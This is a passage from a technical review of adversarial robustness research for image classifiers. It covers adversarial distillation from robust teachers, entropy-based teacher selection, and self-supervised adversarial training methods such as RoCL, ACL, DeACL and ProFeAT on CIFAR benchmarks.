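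Lee and Chung attribute the damage to the teacher's confidence, which they measure by entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it has a maximum of 2.30, when all are equally likely. When the student's attack does not transfer to the teacher, the teacher still puts nearly all its probability on one class, so its output works much like a hard label. The student then overfits as it would in plain adversarial training. Students trained on different halves of the data also disagreed more under attack when their teacher was confident.

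To test the effect of confidence directly, Lee and Chung kept the Rebuffi teacher, one of the two good ones, and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its predictions. The disagreement between students rose steadily with the share of the true label, and overfitting rose with the disagreement. Because the teacher stayed the same, differences in teacher architecture or training data cannot explain this result.

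Another experiment fits the explanation less well. After 90 epochs with the Bartoldson teacher, Lee and Chung continued training on only the 4,839 images whose attacks transferred at that stage. The student reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% after continued training on the other 45,161 images and 44.42% on the full set. This is a strong result for about a tenth of the data. But if the other images were mainly harmful, removing them should have raised robustness above the full-data result. Lee and Chung attribute the lack of improvement to the loss of training data.

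### Reweighting the images with SAAD

Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), therefore keeps every image but changes how much each one counts:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\; L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i)$$

$L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing distillation method, here AdaAD with IGDM. If the teacher stays certain about an image under the student's attack, that image gets a weight near zero. Entropy replaces the transferability test because that test requires attacking the large teacher separately for every image.

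Lee and Chung support this substitution by proving that the transfer score is at least $H + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability in the teacher's prediction under its own attack. The transfer score is the left side of the transferability condition minus the right side, so it is zero or more for a transferable sample. The bound is correct but almost useless. With $C$ classes, $H$ is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound is never above zero. It therefore cannot be used to identify the images whose attacks transfer clearly, and the case for entropy weights has to rest on experiments.

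With the Gowal teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack with SAAD and 44.76% with AdaAD and IGDM alone. However, SAAD also averages the network's weights over the later epochs, a common remedy for overfitting. Adding the same averaging to AdaAD and IGDM gave 48.18%. About 3.4 of the 5.6 points come from averaging, and the remaining 2.2 from the entropy weights and an approximate attack that needs less compute.

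A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mostly those that SAAD gives less weight. This raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 49.72%. On CIFAR-100, with a teacher that scored 42.66%, SAAD reached 27.58%, nearly three points above AdaAD with IGDM.

SAAD repairs most of the harm a bad teacher does, but it does not turn the teacher's extra robustness into a better student. With the Bartoldson teacher, the SAAD student reached 50.34%, while AdaAD and IGDM reached 53.45% with the Chen teacher, which is almost 17 points less robust. Changing the teacher is therefore the better option when it is possible. SAAD is more useful when the teacher is fixed or its quality is unknown, and it does no harm with a good teacher. With a larger version of the Chen network, it scored 52.69%, compared with 52.55% for AdaAD and IGDM.

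### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

The transferability results show which teachers fail, but not why a teacher's confidence harms the student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm to a particular group of training images.

They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers above. They took every network at the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy, before late overfitting set in, and attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10-step PGD. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under this attack, and robustly learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The last two columns below count the images that all ten networks trained with one method misclassified.

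| Architecture | Learnable, all 60 | Unlearnable, all 60 | Unlearnable, PGD training | Unlearnable, ARD with Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 19,385 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 21,899 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 19,610 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 16,397 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the training images for MobileNetV2 to 3% for WideResNet-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks lack the capacity to represent the robust features needed to classify these images, and that the images are not defective.

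The results for individual methods complicate this conclusion. With PGD training, the count falls by more than 80% from the smallest network to the largest, but with the Chen teacher it falls by only 19%. The number of learnable images does not grow with network size either. This may be because large networks trained on hard labels have already memorised many difficult images by their best epoch, though this is an inference. The small sets for large networks would then partly reflect memorisation rather than a greater ability to learn robust features.

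Lee and Chung provide stronger evidence about what a small network does with the unlearnable images. They shuffled these images' labels and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, so it must have memorised them. Its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels, whereas shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. The network therefore learned almost nothing from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that carried over to new images.

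### A two-layer model of good and bad teachers

Lee and Chung built a mathematical model of this process. Each artificial image has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, and the rest contain random noise unrelated to the label. In a learnable image the signal is $\alpha y\,\mathbf{u}$, and in an unlearnable image it is $\alpha y\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. Both features are robust because the attack is too small to erase them.

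The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors $\mathbf{w}_r$. Its score simplifies to

$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle \mathbf{w}_r, \mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

where $\mathbf{x}_p$ is patch $p$. A positive score means a prediction of +1. Lee and Chung represent limited capacity by forcing every weight vector to stay perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so the student cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable image at all.

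Both teachers classify learnable images confidently and correctly. The "good" teacher does not use $\mathbf{v}$ and gives each label a probability of one half on unlearnable images. The "bad" teacher uses $\mathbf{v}$ and gives the correct label a probability close to one on those images. The bad teacher is the better classifier, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

The difference shows up in the gradient. If $q$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct label is

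$$\sigma\big(y f(X)\big) - q$$

On an unlearnable image, the student's score starts near zero, a probability of 0.5. With the good teacher, $q$ is also 0.5, so the gradient is about zero and the student learns almost nothing from the image. With the bad teacher, $q$ is nearly 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and each step pushes the student's score up. Because the student cannot detect $\mathbf{v}$, it can raise its score only by responding to the random noise in that particular image. This process speeds up because the cube makes the gradient through a weight vector grow with the square of its current response.

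An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise. In Lee and Chung's simulation, each patch has 100 numbers, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the signal has a strength of 5 and the perturbation budget is 0.5. Suppose one weight vector has a response of 1 to the signal, and another has a response of 1 to a memorised noise patch. The signal occupies a single number, so the attacker can only reduce it from 5 to 4.5, which lowers the first response to 0.9. The noise pattern is spread over nearly all 100 numbers, so shifting each by 0.5 against the pattern changes the second response by about 1. The attacker can do this in all three noise patches of a new image. After cubing, the signal contributes about +0.7 and the three noise patches together contribute about −3, so the student gives the wrong answer even though it has learned the right feature.

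The main theorem makes this precise. With high probability, the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ from either teacher. Its robust error on new learnable images then satisfies

$$\text{good teacher: } \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{rob}} \le o(1), \qquad\qquad \text{bad teacher: } \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{rob}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - o(1)$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Under attack, the good teacher's student makes almost no errors and the bad teacher's student does no better than guessing. The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited number of training steps, but that limit is longer than the time memorisation takes with the bad teacher. A companion theorem covers adversarial training without a teacher, which succeeds if every training image is learnable and fails in the same way if a few are not.

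### How closely the model fits real training

The proof depends on several simplifications. It covers only two classes, and it assumes that the student cannot detect $\mathbf{v}$ instead of deriving this from the student's size. The number of unlearnable images is tiny and grows at most with the logarithm of the dimension, whereas 10% of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18. The dimension must also be at least roughly the square of the number of training images, which for CIFAR-10 would mean billions of dimensions instead of the actual 3,072. Lee and Chung's simulation, with 100 dimensions and 200 images, is also far from meeting this condition but shows the predicted pattern, so the condition may matter more for the proof than for the effect.

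A more serious simplification is that the attacker may change only the signal patch during training but the whole input at test time. The student in the model therefore never trains against the perturbations that later defeat it. Lee and Chung argue that the failure is more telling because it occurs in such an easy setting. But real PGD perturbs the whole image and would penalise some of the memorised noise directions during training, so the model may exaggerate the harm.

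Tests on CIFAR-10 support the main prediction. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, a ResNet-18's robust test accuracy fell under plain PGD training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

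Changing the perturbation budget gives another test, because a smaller budget makes more images learnable. Each row below uses the same budget for training and testing.

| Budget | Unlearnable images, ResNet-18 | Student of Chen teacher, robust | Student of Gowal teacher, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
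| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

When almost no images are unlearnable, the choice of teacher hardly matters. But at 4/255, where only 1.3% of the images are unlearnable, the two students differ by 6.6 points. Either a few unlearnable images harm the student a lot, or counting an image as unlearnable only when all 60 networks fail on it leaves out many images that cause the same problem.

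The account is also hard to reconcile with results from teachers that are no larger than the student. The ResNet-18 teacher in the earlier comparison cannot rely on features that a ResNet-18 cannot represent, yet its students did worse than TRADES. Lee and Chung also trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and used two versions of it to teach new ResNet-18s. The version from its best epoch reduced overfitting, while the version from its last epoch, which had already overfitted, increased it. These cases suggest that confident predictions on hard training images are harmful whatever their cause, and that a difference in capacity is only one possible cause. This is an inference, since the theorem covers only teachers that have not memorised any noise.

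### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The theory implies that a robust teacher is preferable if it is uncertain about the images the student cannot learn. Training 60 networks to find those images would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung train a single PGD model of the student's architecture. They take this model at its best epoch and collect the training images it misclassifies under attack. They then attack these images with 10-step PGD and average the entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions. For 19 RobustBench teachers, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy.

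They also compared a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher is a WideResNet-70-16 that scores 66.10% under AutoAttack. Its average entropy on the unlearnable images is 0.059, about the same as a prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another. The high-entropy teacher is a WideResNet-34-20 that scores 57.71%. Its average entropy on those images is 1.882, about the same as an even split between six or seven classes.

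| Method | Low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | High-entropy teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The less robust teacher produced students that were almost ten points more robust on average and slightly more accurate on clean images. Switching teachers made about twice as much difference as switching from the worst method to the best. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of entropy. The experiment that mixed true labels into one teacher's predictions is better evidence on that point.

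Overfitting explains only part of the gap. Between their best and last epochs, students of the low-entropy teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy, while students of the high-entropy teacher lost 0.53. Their final averages under 20-step PGD were 42.46% and 54.97%. If the losses were measured with the same attack, as in Lee and Chung's earlier paper, the averages at the best epoch were about 49.7% and 55.5%. Stopping each student at its best epoch would then close more than half of the gap without extra training. The theory of noise memorisation does not directly explain the remaining gap of about six points, which existed before the late decline.

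High entropy alone also does not make a good teacher. A network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy but teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become through ordinary adversarial training, and the rule makes sense only among such teachers.

### Refining the teacher with the student's feedback

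Choosing another teacher and reweighting the images both leave the teacher itself unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, adjust the teacher to the student instead. Their method first distils a student in the usual way and freezes it. It then trains the teacher for 20 epochs to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,T(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_{\mathrm{inv}})\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

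Here $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the permitted perturbation of the image that moves the teacher's prediction furthest from the student's clean prediction. The first term pulls the teacher's prediction back towards that clean prediction. The other input, $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$, is the reverse of an adversarial example: the image is changed to lower the student's loss, which makes the student's answer more reliable. Finally, the student trains for another 30 epochs with the refined teacher.

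A teacher that learns from a weaker student could pick up the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that the teacher gives the correct answer if the student's probability for the correct class exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $m$ and the divergence between the student's prediction and the teacher's is below $m^2/2$. For student probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.3 and the divergence must be below 0.045. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not guarantee that refinement improves the teacher.

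The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, one cycle raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.02% to 52.22% with AdaAD, and from 52.65% to 53.10% with AdaAD and IGDM. In Lee and Chung's experiments, repeated AdaAD runs had a standard deviation of nearly 0.2 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Some of the improvement also comes from the longer training. For a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, 30 more epochs with the original teacher raised AutoAttack accuracy from 25.55% to 26.15%, compared with 26.40% when the teacher was refined first. Extra training therefore accounts for 0.60 of the 0.85 points gained. With a ResNet-18 student, it accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.39 points.

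One ablation fits Lee and Chung's account. When Li and colleagues refined the teacher on the true labels instead of the student's predictions, the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 23.64%, more than four points below the result without refinement. Training on hard labels usually makes a network more confident, which could be why the teacher became worse. Training it on the student's predictions should make it less certain where the student is uncertain. Both explanations are inferences. The main experiments also do not test whether CARD can improve a teacher that produces poor students, because its CIFAR-10 teachers, which score 53.77% and 54.33%, already produce good ones.

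### Feature matching with the same teachers

In all these results, the teacher supervises the student through its outputs. Neither *CARD* nor either of Lee and Chung's papers reports an experiment that matches the student's internal features to those of the teachers that failed. Lee and Chung set aside feature matching on clean images as a separate line of work that gives up some robustness to save computation.

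The two-layer model suggests that feature matching could cause the same problem, though this is an inference. If a teacher has an internal feature that responds to $\mathbf{v}$, a student that cannot detect $\mathbf{v}$ will have a feature error on every unlearnable image. It can reduce that error only by memorising noise, just as it does to match a confident output. An uncertain output might not protect the student either. A teacher can split its probability evenly between two classes and still have large, distinctive activations, which a squared-error loss would train the student to copy.

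The closest existing evidence comes from Vaishnavi and colleagues, whose VGG-11 student was about half as robust after copying a ResNet-50's features as after adversarial training alone. This drop resembles robust saturation, but they did not measure the teacher's entropy or check for memorisation. Repeating the four-teacher comparison with a feature loss, with and without output matching, would settle the question.

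## Self-supervised alignment during adversarial training

Distillation from a robust teacher requires first training that teacher adversarially, usually with labels. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because it trains a network on tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. This suits adversarial training, which needs more data than ordinary training. Researchers have used self-supervision as a side task during labelled adversarial training, as a loss that pulls together the features of an image and its attacked copy, and as a way to train a teacher on clean images for a robust student.

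### Predicting rotations as a side task

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, kept the labels and gave the network a second job. The program turns each attacked image $x'$ by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a small extra head on the penultimate features predicts the angle $r$. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}\mathrm{CE}\big(r,\, f_{\mathrm{rot}}(R_r(x'))\big)$$

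where $R_r$ is the rotation, $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the prediction of the extra head and λ is 0.5. The idea is that a network can recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but needs its shape to tell which way up it is.

During training, a 10-step PGD attack raises both the classification and rotation-prediction losses, though Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the classification loss alone also works. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation prediction raised a WideResNet-40-2's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was the same under 100-step PGD, and a gradient-free attack found no sign of gradient masking. But adding rotation prediction to TRADES gained only 1.22 points, so TRADES already provides most of the benefit. These tests also predate AutoAttack.

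The rotation task does not align features, because its loss never compares the attacked image's features with a target.

### Pulling an image and its attacked copy together

Contrastive learning does compare features. In SimCLR, a standard method, the program makes two views of each image by randomly cropping it and changing its colours. A backbone and a projection head turn each view into a vector $z$. The loss rewards similarity between two views of the same image and penalises similarity to views of other images:

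$$C(z, z^{+}) = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(z,z^{+})/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(\cos(z,z_k^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here $z^{+}$ is the other view of the same image, the $z_k^{-}$ are views of other images and τ is a temperature. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is one other image. If the similarities are 0.9 to the matching view and 0.1 to the other image, the loss is 0.18. An attack that changes them to 0.3 and 0.7 raises the loss to 1.17. PGD can therefore attack the network without a label, by making an image's representation more similar to another image's than to that of its own matching view.

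*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) presents RoCL, which uses PGD to alter one view of an image to maximise its contrastive loss against the other view. Training then treats the attacked view as an additional match for the same image, and a second, weighted term applies the contrastive loss directly to the attacked view. To evaluate RoCL, Kim and colleagues discarded the projection head, froze the backbone and trained a linear probe on clean, labelled images.

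A ResNet-18 trained with plain SimCLR reached 91.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.63% under PGD. RoCL reached 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% under PGD, close to the 44.50% that Kim and colleagues measured for labelled adversarial training. In *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 39.54% for RoCL under PGD but only 23.38% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

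ACL, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attacks both views. A 5-step PGD attack changes them together to maximise the contrastive loss between them, and training minimises

$$C(z_1, z_2) + C(z_1', z_2')$$

where the primes mark the attacked views. The clean and attacked views use the same weights but separate batch normalization. Jiang and colleagues also tried attacking one view or using only the attacked pair, and found that this combination worked best.

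ACL was used mainly to produce starting weights for adversarial training with labels. When that training used TRADES, ACL raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD attack from 49.36% to 52.82% on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy from 79.90% to 82.19%. The benefit was much larger when labels were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the images, an existing semi-supervised method reached 41.88% clean and 30.46% robust accuracy. Starting from ACL's weights raised these to 75.66% and 50.67%.

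### Why contrastive learning and adversarial training interfere

With a frozen backbone, ACL still falls well short of adversarial training with labels. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) attributes much of this gap to the random changes that create the views. Contrastive learning needs these changes to be strong. If two views of a cat are almost identical, the network can match them by trivial details and does not learn to group different cats. Strong crops and colour changes make views of different cats overlap, so the network groups them without labels.

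The same changes harm adversarial training in two ways. First, they make the training images look less like the test images, so robustness learned on the altered images carries over less well. By one statistical measure, the gap between training and test images is about six times as large as with the mild crops and flips used in labelled adversarial training.

Second, strong changes can make images from different classes nearly identical. With mild changes, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot turn both into the same image. But a tight crop of a cat and a tight crop of a truck may both be solid black. No network can give identical inputs different features, and training it to do so distorts the boundary between the classes.

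Even the best medium strength reached only 41.79% robust accuracy, compared with 46.23% for labelled adversarial training. Luo and colleagues therefore start with strong changes to the images and weaken them in steps during training, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one. They then group the images into clusters and fine-tune the network adversarially, using the clusters as labels. The full method, DynACL++, reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.62% for ACL.

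Zhang and colleagues list other conflicting settings. Self-supervised learning typically uses a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.00001, while adversarial training works best with a value about 50 times higher. Contrastive learning also needs other images in its loss to prevent collapse, which labels already prevent in ordinary adversarial training. A method that trains for both goals at once has to compromise on these settings.

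### DeACL's two stages

DeACL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids these compromises by separating the two tasks. In the first stage, SimCLR trains a teacher for 1,000 epochs without any attacks, using strong changes and low weight decay. In the second, the frozen teacher's features take the place of labels in adversarial training, with mild changes and high weight decay. The student $S$ minimises

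$$-\cos\big(S(x), T(x)\big) - \lambda\,\cos\big(S(x'), S(x)\big)$$

with λ = 2. The first term pulls the student's clean features towards the teacher's. The second keeps the student's features steady under attack. This is the structure of TRADES, with feature vectors instead of labels and class probabilities. The attack is 5-step PGD, which minimises the similarity between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$. The teacher only ever sees clean images, so its own lack of robustness does not corrupt the targets.

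Ablations show that DeACL's robustness depends heavily on the settings of its second stage. Its ResNet-18 scored 45.31% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Reducing the weight decay to 0.000001, the value used in RoCL and ACL, lowered this to 34.77%. Adding a contrastive term lowered it to 34.18%, and using strong augmentation on both clean and attacked images lowered it to 6.93%.

Separating the stages also saves computation. Suppose self-supervised learning needs 10 times as many epochs as labelled training, and adversarial training makes each epoch 7 times slower. Doing both at once takes 70 times as long as ordinary training, while doing them in turn takes about 17 times as long. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, counted the total forward or backward passes over the training set for each method. The table lists these counts with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with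 a linear probe on a frozen backbone.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% | 6,000 |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 12,000 |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 1,700 |
| TRADES, with labels | 83.74% | 49.35% | 47.60% | 1,210 |

DeACL looks almost five points more robust than TRADES under PGD but is two points less robust under AutoAttack. PGD results are therefore weak evidence of how methods without labels compare with methods that use them.

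The gaps between the self-supervised methods shrink when the whole network is then adversarially trained with labels. RoCL reaches 47.88% under AutoAttack, ACL 49.27% and DeACL 50.39%, compared with 46.19% for training from scratch. The gap between RoCL and DeACL falls from 22 points to 2.5, so tests with a frozen backbone better reflect differences in the features themselves.

### How closely to match a clean teacher

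DeACL gains little from larger networks, which led Addepalli and colleagues to ask whether its student was copying the teacher too closely. They ran controlled comparisons on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10 as both teacher and student. They measured robust accuracy under GAMA, an attack that is faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. The clean teacher, trained with SimCLR, had 70.85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The robust teacher, trained with TRADES and labels, had 59.88% clean and 25.89% robust accuracy. They trained all students with DeACL's form of loss.

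| Teacher | Projection head on student | Student, clean | Student, robust | Cosine similarity of features to teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, self-supervised | No | 50.71% | 24.63% | 0.78 |
| Clean, self-supervised | Yes | 57.51% | 24.10% | 0.18 |
| Robust, labelled | No | 54.86% | 27.17% | 0.94 |

When the student copied the clean teacher directly, its clean accuracy was 20 points lower than the teacher's. The projection head recovered almost seven of those points, while robust accuracy fell by half a point. The head lets the student's features differ from the teacher's, and the linear probe still uses the student's features.

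Even with a similarity of 0.18, the student may have learned much of the teacher's information in a different arrangement, along with information that the teacher's final features lack. Suppose the teacher's features are (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a truck, and the student's are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is zero, but both sets separate the classes perfectly, and a trainable head could learn to swap the two numbers.

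By contrast, the robust teacher's student matched it most closely and was the most robust of the three, slightly exceeding the teacher. A close match therefore seems to help when the teacher's features suit the student's task and hurt otherwise. Addepalli and colleagues argue that a teacher's last layer emphasises the features its training rewarded. For SimCLR, these are features that tell individual images apart, rather than ones that help recognise classes or resist attacks. A loss on the similarity of whole feature vectors gives most weight to these dominant features and suppresses weaker ones that the student may need.

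However, the robust teacher also learned from labels, so robustness is not the only difference between the two teachers. A companion experiment without attacks suggests that labels matter a lot. The same self-supervised teacher produced a student with 64.90% clean accuracy, while a teacher trained with labels, deliberately undertrained to 69.96%, produced one with 71.73%. Adding a head to the self-supervised teacher's student raised its accuracy to 73.14%, above the teacher's own. Much of the head's benefit thus comes from the mismatch between self-supervised learning and classification, and would exist without an adversary.

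This experiment also shows that the head takes on the teacher-specific form, while the features before it remain more useful for classification. The similarity to the teacher was 0.92 at the head's output but only 0.19 at the student's features. A classifier trained on the head's output scored 64.67%, about the same as the student without a head.

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to train a classifier on the teacher and have the student match its class scores, instead of training a new classifier on the student. This raised the adversarially trained student's clean accuracy from 50.71% to 54.48% but lowered its robust accuracy to 23.20%. The comparisons do not include a robust teacher with a projection head, so it is unclear whether a looser match would also help with a robust teacher.

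Recent evidence from a stricter kind of robustness also favours robust teachers. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses labelled training to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. The training computes a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ on each student feature over all permitted perturbations, and bounds the worst possible mismatch with the teacher's clean features $t_i$ by

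$$\sum_i \max\big\{(l_i - t_i)^2,\,(u_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

If a student feature can range from 0.2 to 0.9 and the teacher's is 0.5, that feature adds (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 to the loss, whichever attack one uses. The full method mixes these limits with features from an ordinary attack. De Palma found that the method needed a robust teacher to succeed. The student and teacher share an architecture, and the loss acts directly on the penultimate features, so this is another case where closely matching a robust teacher works.

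### Where the projection head helps

Zhang and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about projection heads. Adding one in DeACL's second stage lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.17% to 78.80% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 45.31% to 42.48%. Addepalli and colleagues tested a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on a harder dataset, CIFAR-100. This may explain part of the disagreement, since they argue that larger students overfit more to the teacher's task. Their results also show that the head's setup matters a great deal.

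| Head on student | Head on teacher | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.35% | 27.86% |
| New, trainable | None | 63.07% | 26.57% |
| Teacher's own, frozen | None | 40.43% | 22.23% |
| New, trainable, shared | Shared with student | 53.43% | 27.23% |
| Teacher's own, frozen | Teacher's own, frozen | 61.05% | 27.41% |

If the two networks share a trainable head, its output collapses and the benefit disappears. ProFeAT instead reuses the head from the teacher's SimCLR training and freezes it on both networks. The student's features can then differ from the teacher's in ways that don't change the head's output. The head needs at least two layers with a non-linear function between them, as a single linear layer left the student's clean accuracy at 53.35%.

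No arrangement with a head was more robust than the one without. The head improves clean accuracy but slightly reduces robustness. This also fits the result that it did not make DeACL's smaller student more robust.

### The full ProFeAT method

ProFeAT applies DeACL's two loss terms both at the features and at the head's output. Writing $f$ for the features and $p$ for the head's output, it minimises

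$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k\in\{f,p\}}\Big[\cos\big(T_k(x), S_k(x)\big) + \beta\,\cos\big(S_k(x), S_k(x')\big)\Big]$$

with β = 8. The 5-step PGD attack minimises $\cos(T_p(x), S_p(x')) + \cos(S_f(x), S_f(x'))$, pushing the head's output away from the teacher's and the features away from their clean values.

Matching the teacher only at the head and enforcing steadiness only at the features produced a student with 59.72% clean and 1.38% robust accuracy. Increasing β to 100 made the features collapse, and clean accuracy fell to 8.23%.

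Pulling the attacked features towards the teacher's clean features, instead of the student's own, also worked less well. Clean accuracy rose from 61.05% to 65.34%, but robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 22.40%. Zhang and colleagues also found that matching the teacher directly worked less well. This is probably because the student's clean features can change during training to become easier to keep stable under attack, while a clean teacher's features are fixed and were learned without accounting for attacks.

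ProFeAT also gives the student images strongly altered by AutoAugment, which applies colour changes and geometric distortions, while the teacher receives only mildly cropped images. AutoAugment accounts for most of the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-100, adding only the head to DeACL raised clean accuracy from 52.90% to 57.66% and robust accuracy from 24.66% to 25.04%. Adding only AutoAugment raised robust accuracy to 27.13% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 52.83%.

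That seems to contradict DeACL's sharp loss of robustness with strong augmentations. Giving both networks AutoAugment images worked almost as well, with 60.76% clean and 27.21% robust accuracy, so the difference in the teacher's input does not explain the discrepancy. AutoAugment may be less harmful because it does not include the tight crops that make different classes look alike.

The final comparison tests every method, including TRADES, with AutoAttack and a newly trained linear classifier. DeACL and ProFeAT use the same SimCLR teacher, which is better than the one in DeACL's original tests.

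| Network and dataset | TRADES, clean / robust | DeACL, clean / robust | ProFeAT, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.74% / 47.60% | 80.05% / 48.15% | 81.68% / 47.02% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.07% / 23.14% | 51.53% / 21.91% | 53.47% / 22.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.50% / 51.59% | 83.83% / 48.85% | 87.62% / 51.95% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.87% / 25.72% | 52.92% / 23.82% | 61.08% / 26.81% |

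On the larger network, ProFeAT is about three points more robust than DeACL and slightly better than TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy, although it uses labels only for the final layer. It loses this advantage on the smaller ResNet-18, where TRADES has higher clean accuracy and slightly higher robust accuracy than ProFeAT, and DeACL is the most robust of the three on CIFAR-10.

A better clean teacher produces a better student here, whereas the benefit saturates with robust teachers. Extending the SimCLR teacher's training from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised its clean accuracy from 55.73% to 70.85% and the student's robust accuracy from 20.86% to 27.41%. The relationship is weaker across different self-supervised methods. Teachers trained with SimSiam and DINO had almost equal clean accuracy, 68.60% and 68.75%, but their students' robust accuracy was 26.69% and 24.80%.

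### Large self-supervised models and adaptation after deployment

These methods are more useful if they can draw on existing large models. Addepalli and colleagues tried this with a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using a teacher trained on ImageNet without labels. On CIFAR-100, the ProFeAT student reached 65.08% clean accuracy and 21.52% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.34% and 17.49% for DeACL. The transformer was four points more accurate on clean images than the WideResNet-34-10 but five points less robust, despite having almost twice as many parameters, so better clean features did not by themselves bring more robustness.

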